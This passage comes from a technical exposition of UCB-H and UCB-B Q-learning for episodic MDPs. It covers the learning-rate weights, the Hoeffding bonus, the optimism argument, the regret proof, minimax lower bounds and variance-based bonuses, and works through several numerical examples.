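Line 2 needs no randomness and no separate index because the estimates in UCB-H's table already include the bonuses. UCB1 adds the bonus when choosing an arm, and the bonus of a neglected arm grows with $\ln t$. In UCB-H, an action's estimate changes only when the learner takes that action, so the learner retries a neglected action only after the estimates of the other actions have fallen. UCB-H doesn't need a growing bonus because $\iota=\log(SAT/p)$ includes the total number of steps $T$ from the start.

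The learner therefore has to know $T$ in advance, as Tao (2020) points out in lecture notes on the algorithm. The standard solution is the doubling trick, in which the learner guesses a value for $T$ and, whenever the run reaches it, doubles the guess and starts afresh. In *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a version for discounted problems that doesn't require this. Its logarithmic factor depends on the number of visits to the state-action pair so far, rather than on $T$.

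The learner updates the table for step $h$ only after it has acted at step $h$, and it doesn't use that table to choose an action again until the next episode. The policy is therefore fixed within an episode, even though the learner updates a table at every step. For the same reason, the value $V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$ in line 5 is unchanged since the start of the episode.

The computation is cheap. Each step changes one estimate and compares the $A$ actions in one state. Jin and colleagues count this as constant time per step, while Ménard, Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *UCB Momentum Q-learning*, include the comparison and count $A$ operations. By their reckoning, a model-based learner needs at least about $SA$ operations per step, and UCBVI, which replans fully after each episode, needs about $S^2A$. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 operations against 10,000 and 10 million. The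 memory is the table of $SAH$ estimates and an equally large table of counts. (The learner can recompute the state values when it needs them.)

### A weighted average of past targets

Suppose the learner has taken action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ exactly $t$ times, in episodes $k_1,\dots,k_t$. Substituting the update into itself gives

$$Q_h(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\,y_i+\alpha_t^0H,\qquad y_i=b_i+V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s_{h+1}^{k_i})+r_h(s,a),$$

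where $y_i$ is the $i$-th target and $V_{h+1}^{k_i}$ is the state value that the learner held in episode $k_i$. The weight of the $i$-th target is $\alpha_t^i=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_{i+1})\cdots(1-\alpha_t)$, as in any Q-learning, and $\alpha_t^0$ is the weight left on the initial value, which is zero from the first visit on. The remaining weights sum to 1. They shrink going back in time: the weight of target $i$ is $i/(H+i)$ times the weight of target $i+1$.

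Jin and colleagues plot the weights for $H=10$ after 1,000 visits and compare them with those from two other learning rates. The numbers behind such a plot follow from the formula:

| Learning rate | Weight on first 500 targets | Weight on last 100 targets | Equivalent number of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | 50% | 10% | 1,000 |
| $(H+1)/(H+t)$ | 0.05% | 68% | 174 |
| $1/\sqrt t$ | practically 0 | 96% | 62 |

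The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives the number of equally weighted samples that would average out random noise just as well.

Jin and colleagues describe their choice as keeping roughly the last $1/H$ of the samples and forgetting the rest. This is correct to within an order of magnitude. In the table, the last tenth of the samples carries about two thirds of the weight, and the last fifth carries about nine tenths.

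### Stale values and noisy ones

Equal weights are best for averaging out noise, but they count old targets, which contain poor early estimates, as much as new ones. This can make learning very slow even in a problem without randomness. Suppose each episode has 20 steps, with one state, one action, no reward and no bonuses. Every true value is then 0, but all estimates start at 20. At the last step, the estimate drops to 0 after one episode. At step 19, the first target is 20 and all later ones are 0, so the estimate after $t$ episodes is $20/t$. At step 18, the estimate is the average of the past estimates for step 19, which is about $20(\ln t)/t$. The decline gets slower with each step further back. At step 1, the estimate is still about 18 after a million episodes, and it takes about 200 million to fall to 10.

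With the learning rate $(H+1)/(H+t)$, the same estimate falls to 10 after a little over 30 episodes and is below 0.01 after 100. The $1/t$ rule needs a number of episodes that grows roughly like $e^H$. Jin and colleagues say their rate is crucial for avoiding regret exponential in $H$, and list it as one of two lessons for practitioners, along with UCB exploration. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, still gives the same advice.

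With the rate $1/\sqrt t$, stale values lose their weight quickly, but the estimate relies on too few recent samples. After 1,000 visits it is about as noisy as an average of 62 samples, and the fraction of visits that effectively count keeps falling. The error shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many visits, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

UCB-H's compromise also has a drawback, since it gives up the noise reduction that the old samples could have provided. Ménard and colleagues tried to recover this with UCBMQ, which uses the $1/t$ rate and adds a momentum term that corrects the old next-state values using recent ones. They compared it with UCB-H on a grid of 50 states with 100 steps per episode, averaging over eight runs. Both algorithms used the same bonus, much smaller than the one in the theory, so only the learning rates and the momentum term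 differed. UCBMQ had lower regret, but it stores a separate value function for every state-action pair, which takes as much memory as a transition table.

### Three properties of the weights

The analysis of UCB-H uses the learning rate only through three facts, which Jin and colleagues collect in a single lemma. One concerns the bonuses:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt t}\le\sum_{i=1}^t\frac{\alpha_t^i}{\sqrt i}\le\frac{2}{\sqrt t}.\tag{a}$$

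The learner adds a different bonus at each visit, and the estimate contains a weighted average of them all. By (a), this average lies between $b_t$ and $2b_t$. The old, larger bonuses do linger, but they at most double the total. The lower bound holds because $1/\sqrt i$ is never below $1/\sqrt t$. The upper bound goes by induction. If it holds at $t-1$, then at $t$ the sum is at most

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt t}+(1-\alpha_t)\frac{2}{\sqrt{t-1}}=\frac{(H+1)/\sqrt t+2\sqrt{t-1}}{H+t}\le\frac{H+1+2t}{(H+t)\sqrt t}\le\frac{2}{\sqrt t}.$$

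Another limits the noise:

$$\max_i\alpha_t^i\le\frac{2H}{t},\qquad\sum_{i=1}^t(\alpha_t^i)^2\le\frac{2H}{t}.\tag{b}$$

The latest target has the largest weight, $(H+1)/(H+t)$, which is at most $2H/t$. The weights sum to 1, so the sum of their squares can't exceed the largest weight.

The remaining property controls how errors pass from one step of the episode to the step before:

$$\sum_{t=i}^\infty\alpha_t^i=1+\frac1H.\tag{c}$$

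In (c) the visit $i$ is fixed and $t$ runs over all later times. The target from visit $i$ enters the estimate at that visit and stays in every later version with a shrinking weight, and these weights sum to $1+1/H$. An overestimate of a next-state value therefore raises all the later estimates for the previous step of the episode by a total of at most $1+1/H$ times its size. Over a whole episode these factors multiply to at most $(1+1/H)^H$, which is less than 2.72 for every $H$.

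With a learning rate of $1/t$, the sum in (c) is $\frac1i+\frac1{i+1}+\cdots$, which grows without bound. For the first target, it reaches about 7.5 after 1,000 visits, and the product of ten factors of 7.5 is more than 500 million.

The exact value in (c) looks like a coincidence, but it comes from a telescoping sum. Write $P_t$ for the product of $(j-1)/(H+j)$ over $j=i+1,\dots,t$, with $P_i=1$, so that $\alpha_t^i=\frac{H+1}{H+i}P_t$. For $t>i$,

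$$P_t=\frac{t-1}{H}P_{t-1}-\frac{t}{H}P_t.$$

Adding these equations over all $t>i$ cancels everything on the right except $i/H$. Including the term $P_i=1$, the $P_t$ sum to $(H+i)/H$, and multiplying by $(H+1)/(H+i)$ gives $(H+1)/H$.

### Where the bonus comes from, and why it contains $H^3$

Jin and colleagues take rewards to be fixed numbers for simplicity, so the only noise in a target comes from the random next state. After $t$ visits the accumulated noise is

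$$\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\Big(V_{h+1}^*(s_{h+1}^{k_i})-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V_{h+1}^*(s')\big]\Big).$$

Each term has mean zero given the past, so this is a sum of martingale differences. Optimal values lie between 0 and $H$, so the term for visit $i$ can vary over a range of at most $\alpha_t^iH$. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality says that, with probability at least $1-p'$, the sum is no larger in absolute value than

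$$H\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2/p')\sum_{i=1}^t(\alpha_t^i)^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{H^3\ln(2/p')}{t}},$$

where the last step uses (b).

This bound has to hold for every state, action and step, and for every number of visits up to $K$, because the number of visits is random. That makes $SAH\times K=SAT$ bounds. Giving each a failure probability of $p'=p/(SAT)$ turns the logarithm into $\ln(2SAT/p)$, which differs from $\iota$ only by the factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

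So $c=1$ is enough if $\iota$ includes the 2. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025) uses $c=2$. That value follows from the paper's version of the inequality, which bounds each term's absolute value instead of its range.

Two of the three powers of $H$ under the root come from the range of the values. The third comes from the learning rate, which gives much weight to only about $t/H$ of the $t$ samples. Averaging $t/H$ samples with range $H$ gives an error of order $H\sqrt{H/t}$. With equal weights the bonus could be of order $\sqrt{H^2\iota/t}$, as Ménard and colleagues note, but then stale values would distort the estimate. Favoring recent samples therefore makes the bonus larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

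The bonus is also larger than necessary. For $H=10$ and many visits, the sum of the squared weights is about $5.8/t$, while the bound in (b) is $20/t$. This looser bound alone nearly doubles the bonus. The formula also uses a range of $H$ at every step, although little reward remains near the end of an episode.

### Why the estimates are upper bounds

Subtracting the Bellman optimality equation from the weighted average gives, for an action with at least one visit,

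$$Q_h(s,a)-Q_h^*(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\Big[\big(V_{h+1}^{k_i}-V_{h+1}^*\big)(s_{h+1}^{k_i})+\xi_i+b_i\Big],$$

where $\xi_i$ is the noise at visit $i$, the bracket in the sum above. By (a), the bonuses add up to at least $b_t$, and the noise adds up to at least $-b_t$. What remains is a weighted average of the errors in next-state values. If the values at step $h+1$ were upper bounds in all earlier episodes, this average is not negative, and $Q_h(s,a)\ge Q_h^*(s,a)$. An action with no visits still has the estimate $H$.

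To complete the induction, $V_h$ must also be an upper bound on $V_h^*$. The largest $Q_h(s,a)$ over actions is at least the largest $Q_h^*(s,a)$, which is $V_h^*(s)$. Taking the minimum with $H$ preserves the bound because $V_h^*(s)$ is at most $H$. The induction runs from the last step back to the first, as it does for optimistic estimates in general.

### A small example

Let $H=2$ and $c=\iota=1$, so $b_t=\sqrt{8/t}$. In some state at the last step, the learner has two actions, both with an initial estimate of 2. It happens to take the first and gets a reward of 0.5.

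| Visit | Bonus | Target | Learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.13 | 0.60 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 1.98 |

The first visit raises the estimate from 2 to 3.33, even though the reward was only 0.5 and no further reward follows. The first action now has a higher estimate than the untried one, so the learner repeats it. It doesn't try the second action until the sixth choice, even though the rule is designed to encourage exploration.

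Suppose the second action gives a reward of 1. Its estimate jumps to 3.83, and the learner takes it 12 times in a row before the estimate falls to 1.971, just under the first action's 1.978. The learner then tries the first action again. One visit to each action was enough to learn everything about it, because rewards in this example are fixed and no state follows, but the bonus formula doesn't take that into account.

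### What the cap does and does not limit

The repetition is possible because line 6 caps the state values, but the learner chooses actions using the uncapped estimates in the table.

With more realistic numbers the effect is drastic. Take $H=10$, $\iota=20$ and $c=2$. The first bonus is 283, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 10, and the bonus doesn't fall to 10 until visit 800. By (a), the bonuses inside an estimate add up to at least the current one. So once the learner has taken an action in some state and step, it takes the same action there more than 800 times before it tries another. The state's value stays at the cap for longer still, since a single action with an estimate of 10 or more is enough to keep it there. With five actions, the learner has to pass through the state at that step more than 4,000 times before the value drops below 10 and earlier steps can start to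 learn from it. (Experimenters usually choose much smaller constants.)

Without the cap, an estimate of 283 at step 10 would enter the target at step 9, which has its own bonus of 283, and so on back to step 1, where estimates could reach about 2,800. The cap stops this accumulation. It also keeps the errors in the state values below $H$, which the regret proof requires.

Tightening the initial estimates and the cap on state values makes the repetition worse. At step $h$ the learner can earn at most $H-h+1$ in the rest of the episode, so Tao uses this number instead of $H$ for both. The estimates are still upper bounds, but the untried action in the small example now starts at 1 instead of 2. The estimate of the first action takes 46 visits to fall below 1, so the learner doesn't try the other action until its 47th choice, instead of its sixth.

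Dong and colleagues instead run the update without a cap and keep a second table, $\hat Q$, that stores the smallest value each estimate has ever had. The learner uses $\hat Q$ both to choose actions and to compute next-state values. If every version of an estimate is an upper bound, the smallest version is one too, so $\hat Q$ stays optimistic. Each entry of $\hat Q$ starts at the largest possible value and never increases, so it cannot exceed that value.

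In the small example, $\hat Q$ for the first action stays at 2 for four visits and then falls to 1.98. Until then the two actions are tied. If the learner breaks ties at random, it has an even chance of trying the second action at its second choice. If it always takes the first action on its list, it behaves as before up to the sixth choice. Ménard and colleagues do something similar with state values, which can fall but never rise in their algorithm.

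Dong and colleagues keep two tables because capping the estimate itself at $H$, and using the capped number in the next update, would weaken its protection against unlucky outcomes. Each capping would discard part of the accumulated bonus that provides this protection, so the estimate would no longer be a weighted average of past targets. If the true value is close to $H$, a single unlucky outcome can pull a capped estimate below the true value.

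Zhang and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in AMB, a 2021 algorithm that builds its targets from the rewards of several steps. AMB truncated its estimates at 0 and $H$ inside the update, which invalidated the equation its proof of optimism relies on. They moved the truncation from the estimates to the state values, as in UCB-H.

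## Why the regret bound holds

The main theorem of Jin and colleagues is about UCB-H. There is a constant $c$, the same for every problem, such that for any failure probability $p$ the algorithm with bonus $b_t=c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$ has

$$\text{Regret}(K)\le O\big(\sqrt{H^4SAT\iota}\big)=O\big(\sqrt{H^5SAK\iota}\big)$$

with probability at least $1-p$. (The two forms agree because $T=KH$.) Four times as many episodes double the bound, so the average regret per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

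The proof compares three numbers at each state the learner visits: its estimate $V_h^k$, the optimal value $V_h^*$, and the value $V_h^{\pi_k}$ of the policy it is following. Write

$$E_h=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_h^k-V_h^*\big](s_h^k),\qquad L_h=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[V_h^*-V_h^{\pi_k}\big](s_h^k).$$

$E_h$ is the total excess of the estimates at step $h$ over the optimal values, and $L_h$ is the total loss from following the learner's policies instead of the best one from step $h$ on, so $L_1$ is the regret. The proof bounds $E_h+L_h$ by $E_{h+1}+L_{h+1}$ plus some additional terms, and repeats this until the episode ends, when both totals are zero.

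### The error of one estimate

If the learner has visited a state-action pair $t\ge1$ times at step $h$, in episodes $k_1,\dots,k_t$, the error in the pair's estimate, $Q_h^k-Q_h^*$, is a weighted sum over those visits of the errors in the next-state values used at the time, the noise $\xi_i$ from the random transitions, and the bonuses. With probability at least $1-p$, the weighted noise is at most $b_t$ in absolute value for all pairs, steps and visit counts at once. This bound relies on $\xi_i$ having mean zero given the past, which is true because $\xi_i$ involves only $V^*$, a function that does not depend on the data.

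The learner's own estimates depend on the data, which makes some algorithms much harder to analyze. After each episode, the model-based UCBVI averages its newest values over all recorded transitions, including the ones it used to compute those values, so the errors need not have mean zero. Chen and colleagues therefore split the newest values into $V^*$ and a remainder. The $V^*$ part is easy to bound, but for the remainder they have to bound the error of every transition probability separately, which adds a term of order $S^2AH^3$ to their regret bound.

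Q-learning mostly avoids the problem because it combines each transition with the value in the table at the time, which was already fixed at the start of the episode. A proof could therefore also use the learner's own values in the noise term, but using $V^*$ is simpler.

### Optimism, and a limit on it

The bonuses inside an estimate add up to at least $b_t$, which covers the noise, so by backward induction from step $H$ every estimate is an upper bound. The same breakdown of the error also limits how optimistic an estimate can be. The bonuses add up to at most $2b_t$ and the noise to at most $b_t$, which gives

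$$0\le Q_h^k(s,a)-Q_h^*(s,a)\le\sum_{i=1}^t\alpha_t^i\big(V_{h+1}^{k_i}-V_{h+1}^*\big)(s_{h+1}^{k_i})+3b_t.$$

For a pair with no visits, the difference is at most $H$.

Optimism means that $E_1$ is not negative, so the regret $L_1$ is at most $E_1+L_1$. This is the usual replacement of regret by overestimation.

### From one step to the next

Look at one episode $k$ and one step $h$. The learner takes the action with the highest estimate, and the cap can only lower the state's value, so $V_h^k(s_h^k)$ is at most $Q_h^k(s_h^k,a_h^k)$. Therefore

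$$\big(V_h^k-V_h^{\pi_k}\big)(s_h^k)\le\big(Q_h^k-Q_h^*\big)(s_h^k,a_h^k)+\big(Q_h^*-Q_h^{\pi_k}\big)(s_h^k,a_h^k).$$

In the last bracket both Q-values include the same immediate reward, which cancels. What remains is the expected loss at the next state. The actual next state may be better or worse than average, so the loss there differs from its expectation by a noise term $\zeta_h^k$, which has mean zero because the learner fixed its policy before the episode. Over all episodes, the last bracket adds up to $L_{h+1}+\sum_k\zeta_h^k$. (Jin and colleagues' printed formula for this noise has $V^k$ where it needs $V^{\pi_k}$, and a visit index in the next part of the proof is off by one. Chen and colleagues give a version with both corrected. The bound doesn't change.)

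The other bracket is an estimation error, which now has an upper bound. Summed over episodes, this bound has three terms. First visits to state-action pairs at step $h$ contribute at most $SAH$, since each pair has only one. The bonuses contribute $3\sum_k b_t$, where $t$ is the number of earlier visits to the pair visited in episode $k$. The third term comes from earlier errors in next-state values.

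### Regrouping the old errors

The old errors form a double sum because the estimate in every episode draws on all earlier visits to the same state-action pair, and each of those visits contributes an error from the following step. Adding them up naively counts the same error many times.

The proof swaps the order of summation, so that the terms are grouped by visit rather than by the later episodes whose estimates use those visits. By property (c) of the learning rate, the weights of any one visit in all later estimates sum to exactly $1+1/H$.

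For $H=10$, the target from the first visit has weight 1 at that visit, 0.083 after the second, 0.013 after the third, and almost none after that. The target from visit 100 starts at 0.1 and fades slowly, to 0.090 after visit 101. Each target's weights, summed from its own visit onward, total 1.1.

The run stops after $K$ episodes, so not all of these weights are ever used. Replacing them with the full sum is safe only because the errors are not negative, so the proof needs optimism a second time here. Each visit at step $h$ belongs to exactly one episode, and the old errors therefore add up to at most $(1+1/H)E_{h+1}$. Putting everything together,

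$$E_h+L_h\le\Big(1+\frac1H\Big)E_{h+1}+L_{h+1}+SAH+3\sum_k b_t+\sum_k\zeta_h^k.$$

Since $L_{h+1}$ is also nonnegative, the first two terms are at most $(1+1/H)(E_{h+1}+L_{h+1})$. Moving back one step therefore multiplies the total by at most $1+1/H$, and moving back through the whole episode multiplies it by at most $(1+1/H)^H$. This factor is 2.59 for $H=10$ and is below $e\approx2.72$ for every $H$.

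The proof has to keep $E$ and $L$ separate. Bounding the old errors and the future loss each by the whole of $E_{h+1}+L_{h+1}$ would give a factor of $2+1/H$ per step, which for $H=10$ would multiply the terms in the bound by about 1,670 over ten steps.

The argument also holds with a somewhat larger factor. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that updates its estimates at every visit but acts on an older copy of them. After about $10H^2$ visits to a pair, it refreshes the copy only when the visit count has grown by a fraction $1/(2H(H+1))$, which is under half a percent for $H=10$. The difference between the current estimates and the copy raises the factor from $1+1/H$ to $1+3/H$. For $H=10$, the product of ten such factors rises from 2.59 to 13.8, but the product of $H$ factors stays below $e^3$ for every $H$, so the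 regret is of the same order as before.

### Counting the visits

The remaining task is to add up the bonuses. Every time a pair comes up its count rises, so its next bonus is smaller. If the learner visits a pair $N$ times at step $h$, the bonuses involved are at most

$$c\sqrt{H^3\iota}\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big)\le2c\sqrt{H^3\iota N}.$$

There are $SA$ pairs, and their visit counts at step $h$ add up to $K$. The sum of the square roots is largest when the visits are evenly spread, as with the arms of a bandit, and it is then $\sqrt{SAK}$. So the bonuses cost at most $6c\sqrt{H^3SAK\iota}$ per step. Adding over $H$ steps, with the factor $e$ for the way errors accumulate, gives a total of at most

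$$6ec\sqrt{H^5SAK\iota}.$$

This is the rate in the theorem. Three of the five powers of $H$ inside the square root come from the bonus. The other two come from summing over the $H$ steps, which adds a factor of $H$ outside the root, equivalent to $H^2$ inside it.

The first visits contribute a term of order $H^2SA$, which Chen and colleagues remove by splitting into two cases. If $K\le H^3SA\iota$, the theorem holds trivially, since regret can't exceed $HK$, which is then at most $\sqrt{H^5SAK\iota}$. If $K$ is larger, this square root exceeds $H^2SA$, so the extra term doesn't change the order of the bound. The noise terms $\zeta_h^k$ form a martingale difference sequence, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality their sum is at most of order $H\sqrt{T\iota}$. This bound can also fail with probability $p$, so running the whole argument with $p/2$ keeps the total failure probability at $p$.

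The bonuses, which are the learner's own safety margins, account for nearly all of the regret bound in a problem with 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps per episode and a billion episodes. With $c=1$ (and the factor 2 from the concentration inequality included in $\iota$) and a failure probability of 0.01 for each of the two inequalities, the first visits contribute about 8,000, the transition noise about 2.5 million and the bonuses 3.8 billion. The bound could be lower if the bonuses were smaller. No learner could lose more than 10 per episode, or 10 billion in total. With these constants, the bound drops below that trivial limit only after about 140 million episodes.

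### What goes wrong with a learning rate of 1/t

With the learning rate $1/t$, the sum of the weights in the regrouping step diverges. The factor per step then grows with the number of visits instead of staying at $1+1/H$, which makes the bound useless.

A large upper bound doesn't by itself prove that the algorithm fails, because a loose argument can also produce one. This argument applies the worst factor at every step.

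The 20-step chain with no rewards is separate evidence that the estimates fall slowly. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) gives a lower bound of the same kind for plain Q-learning with a discount factor $\gamma$. It covers learning rates of the form $1/(1+c_\eta(1-\gamma)t)$, which become $1/(1+t)$ when $c_\eta=1/(1-\gamma)$. If $c_\eta$ is at least $\log T$, the initial error in the paper's example keeps a weight of at least $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, after $T$ updates. For the rate $1/(1+t)$, this condition holds for every $T$ up to $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, or about 485 million updates when $\gamma=0.95$.

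Both results are about estimates, though, and a bad estimate reduces reward only if it leads to a bad choice. The chain has a single action, so its regret is zero however wrong the estimates are. If the estimates of two actions are too high by the same amount, their order is still correct. So the exponential slowness of plain Q-learning's estimates with the $1/t$ rate doesn't prove that UCB-H would have exponential regret with that rate. UCBMQ, which adds a momentum term, has a polynomial regret bound with the same rate.

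### The premises

The proof uses five assumptions about the problem.

| Premise | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | Concentration requires a confidence statement for every entry of the table. The counting argument requires the same entries to come up repeatedly. |
| The next state depends only on the current step, state and action | The recursion relies on the Bellman equation, which gives each pair a single value at each step. Concentration relies on the noise having mean zero whatever happened earlier. |
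| The process restarts after $H$ steps | The induction for optimism starts from a value of zero after the last step. The factor $1+1/H$ applies at most $H$ times. |
| Rewards lie between 0 and 1 | Values then lie between 0 and $H$, which sets the size of the bonus and makes $H$ a safe initial estimate. |
| Rewards and transition probabilities are the same in every episode | $V^*$ is a fixed function, and old samples are evidence about the same quantity as new ones. |

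The last premise allows rewards and transition probabilities to differ from one step of an episode to the next, as long as they are the same at a given step in every episode.

The table omits some common assumptions because the bound does not need them. The learner does not have to be able to reach every state. A state it never visits keeps its inflated estimate but adds nothing to $E_h$ or $L_h$, which count only visited states. The starting states need not follow any pattern either, and Bai and colleagues allow an adversary with access to the algorithm to choose them. Regret compares two policies from the same starting state, so a bad start lowers the value of both.

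When a premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees anything, but it doesn't predict that the algorithm will do badly.

### From low regret to a good policy

Someone who wants a single good policy at the end can draw $k$ uniformly from 1 to $K$ and use $\pi_k$, provided that the starting states come from a fixed distribution. The average shortfall, $\text{Regret}(K)/K$, is of order $\sqrt{H^5SA\iota/K}$. This is at most $\varepsilon$ after

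$$K=\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\text{ episodes, or }\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^6SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\text{ steps.}$$

Jin and colleagues give the figure with $H^5$ as a number of "samples", but their calculation counts episodes. Bai and colleagues, whose variant has the same regret bound up to constants, state the figure in episodes.

With $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives 5 million episodes, or 50 million steps, before constants and logarithms. An error of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible total reward. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode takes 32 times as many. The constants from the proof above raise the 5 million episodes to about 16 billion.

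These figures are averages over the draw. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds three times its mean with probability at most 1/3, so with probability at least 2/3 the chosen policy's shortfall is no more than three times the average. Chen and colleagues give the general version, in which allowing a failure probability of $\delta$ multiplies the bound on the shortfall by $1/\delta$. For 99% confidence, the bound becomes 100 times larger, and restoring it to its original size takes 10,000 times as many episodes.

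Testing the policies takes far fewer episodes. If we draw seven past policies independently, the chance that all seven fall short of the optimal value by more than three times the average shortfall is at most $(1/3)^7$, or about 1 in 2,000. In the example, running each policy for about 1,500 more episodes estimates all seven values to within 0.5 with 99% confidence. The policy with the highest estimate is then at most 1 worse than the best of the seven.

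The guarantee covers a policy drawn uniformly at random from the $K$ past policies, but not the last policy itself. The theorem bounds total regret over all episodes, so the final episode can still be bad. UCB-H can easily produce a bad final episode because it returns to a neglected action whenever its estimates for the other actions have fallen far enough, which can happen in any episode, including the last.

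To follow the mixture, the user has to draw one policy at the start of an episode and keep it to the end. Redrawing at every step could combine actions from different policies, and the bound doesn't apply to such combinations. The user doesn't need to store all $K$ policies, because the draw doesn't depend on the results. The user can pick $k$ before learning begins, set the algorithm up for $K$ episodes, and stop just before episode $k$. The table at that point defines $\pi_k$.

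## How close Q-learning comes to the best possible regret

The regret bound for UCB-H is of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$. Jin and colleagues also state that for any learner, there is some problem on which its expected regret is at least of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. The UCB-H bound therefore already has the right dependence on $S$, $A$ and $T$, and is too large by at most a factor of $H$, the number of steps in an episode.

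The excess regret has two causes, each contributing a factor of $\sqrt H$. The Hoeffding bonus allows for next-state values that range from 0 to $H$ at every step, and the learning rate gives almost no weight to most old samples. A better bonus removed the first factor in 2018. A Q-learning algorithm first removed the second in 2020, but its guarantee takes effect only after an extremely large number of steps.

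### A problem that is hard for every learner

Jin and colleagues only sketched a proof of the lower bound. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a complete proof using a different construction, which is essentially a large bandit problem written as an MDP.

The learner starts in a waiting state, where it can stay for up to about a third of the episode. It then walks down a tree in which each action leads to a different branch, until it reaches a leaf. Its action there takes it to a good or a bad state, each with probability 1/2, and it stays in that state until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step in the last part of the episode, and there are no other rewards. A single combination of leaving time, leaf and action at the leaf raises the probability of the good state to $1/2+\varepsilon$.

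Suppose $H=12$, $A=5$ and $S=9$ (the waiting, good and bad states, the root of the tree and five leaves). There are four leaving times, five leaves and five actions, which make 100 combinations. The learner in effect faces 100 slot machines that pay 6 or 0, one of which pays 6 slightly more often than the others.

It takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries to tell a probability of $1/2+\varepsilon$ from 1/2. With $M$ combinations and $K$ episodes, the learner can try each one about $K/M$ times, so if $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{M/K}$ it can't reliably find the good one. It then loses about $H\varepsilon$ in a typical episode, which adds up to

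$$K\cdot H\cdot\sqrt{M/K}=H\sqrt{MK}.$$

$M$ is of order $HSA$, so this is $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, or $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ in terms of steps. With the theorem's constant, the regret on the worst of these problems is at least $\sqrt{H^3SAK}/(48\sqrt6)$ when $K\ge HSA$. In the example with a million episodes, the proof sets $\varepsilon$ to about 0.0035 and shows that every learner has a regret of at least about 10,000 on at least one of the 100 problems. A learner that never found the good combination would have a regret of 21,000.

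The leaving time contributes a factor of $H$ to the number of combinations only because transition probabilities may differ from step to step. If they are the same at every step, the lower bound drops to $\sqrt{HSAT}$. The proof's $\varepsilon$ also depends on $K$, so the hard problem changes with the length of the run. On a fixed problem, regret can eventually grow much more slowly.

The same construction shows that finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy takes at least on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. With $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 50,000 episodes, compared with 5 million for UCB-H, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in both.

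The best regret bound of Jin and colleagues for Q-learning is larger than the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt H$. Both bounds are written $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, but $T$ is the number of steps in the first and the number of episodes in the second. Domingues and colleagues' remark that the algorithm matches their lower bound therefore isn't quite right.

### UCB-B and the variance of a whole episode

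That best bound belongs to UCB-B, whose bonus uses Bernstein's inequality and therefore depends on the variance of the next state's value. At any one step this variance can be as large as $H^2/4$. It can't be that large at every step, however. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and starting state, with fixed rewards,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{total reward})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{Var}_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s_h,a_h)}\big(V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big)\Big].$$

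The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$, and the variances of the $H$ steps can't add up to more than that. For $H=10$ the limit is 25, whereas ten steps that each had a variance of 25 would add up to 250. If a single transition decides whether the learner will earn 0 or 10, the total is certain after it, so later steps add no variance.

The main part of the bonus is of order $\sqrt{H\sigma^2\iota/t}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and the factor $H$ comes from the learning rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over all steps and episodes add up to at most about

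$$\sqrt{H\cdot\sum\sigma^2\cdot\sum\frac1t}\;\approx\;\sqrt{H\cdot KH^2\cdot SAH}=\sqrt{H^3SAT},$$

ignoring logarithms. The sum of $1/t$ is about $SAH$ because each of the $SAH$ entries in the table contributes only a logarithm.

The learner doesn't know the true variance, so UCB-B uses the sample variance of its own estimates for the next states, which takes only a few running totals per entry. Early in learning these estimates are poor, and so is the variance computed from them. The full bound is

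$$O\big(\sqrt{H^3SAT\iota}+\sqrt{H^9S^3A^3}\,\iota^2\big).$$

Ménard and colleagues trace the extra powers of $S$ in the second term to a coarse estimate that the proof uses to compare the sample variance with the true variance. Jin and colleagues say they don't know whether the term is essential or comes from their analysis.

With $S=10$, $A=5$ and $H=10$, the second term of UCB-B's regret bound is about 11 million even without its logarithmic factors. UCB-B's bound is therefore smaller than UCB-H's only after about 500 million steps, and its first term exceeds its second only after 2.5 billion. Including the logarithmic factors raises both step counts.

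### A fixed reference and a small remainder

The $\sqrt H$ that remains in UCB-B's bound comes from forgetting old samples. The learner forgets them because the value it attached to the next state $s'$ at the time goes out of date, even though the record that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$ stays valid. If it attached a fixed number to each state instead, it could use every sample it had collected.

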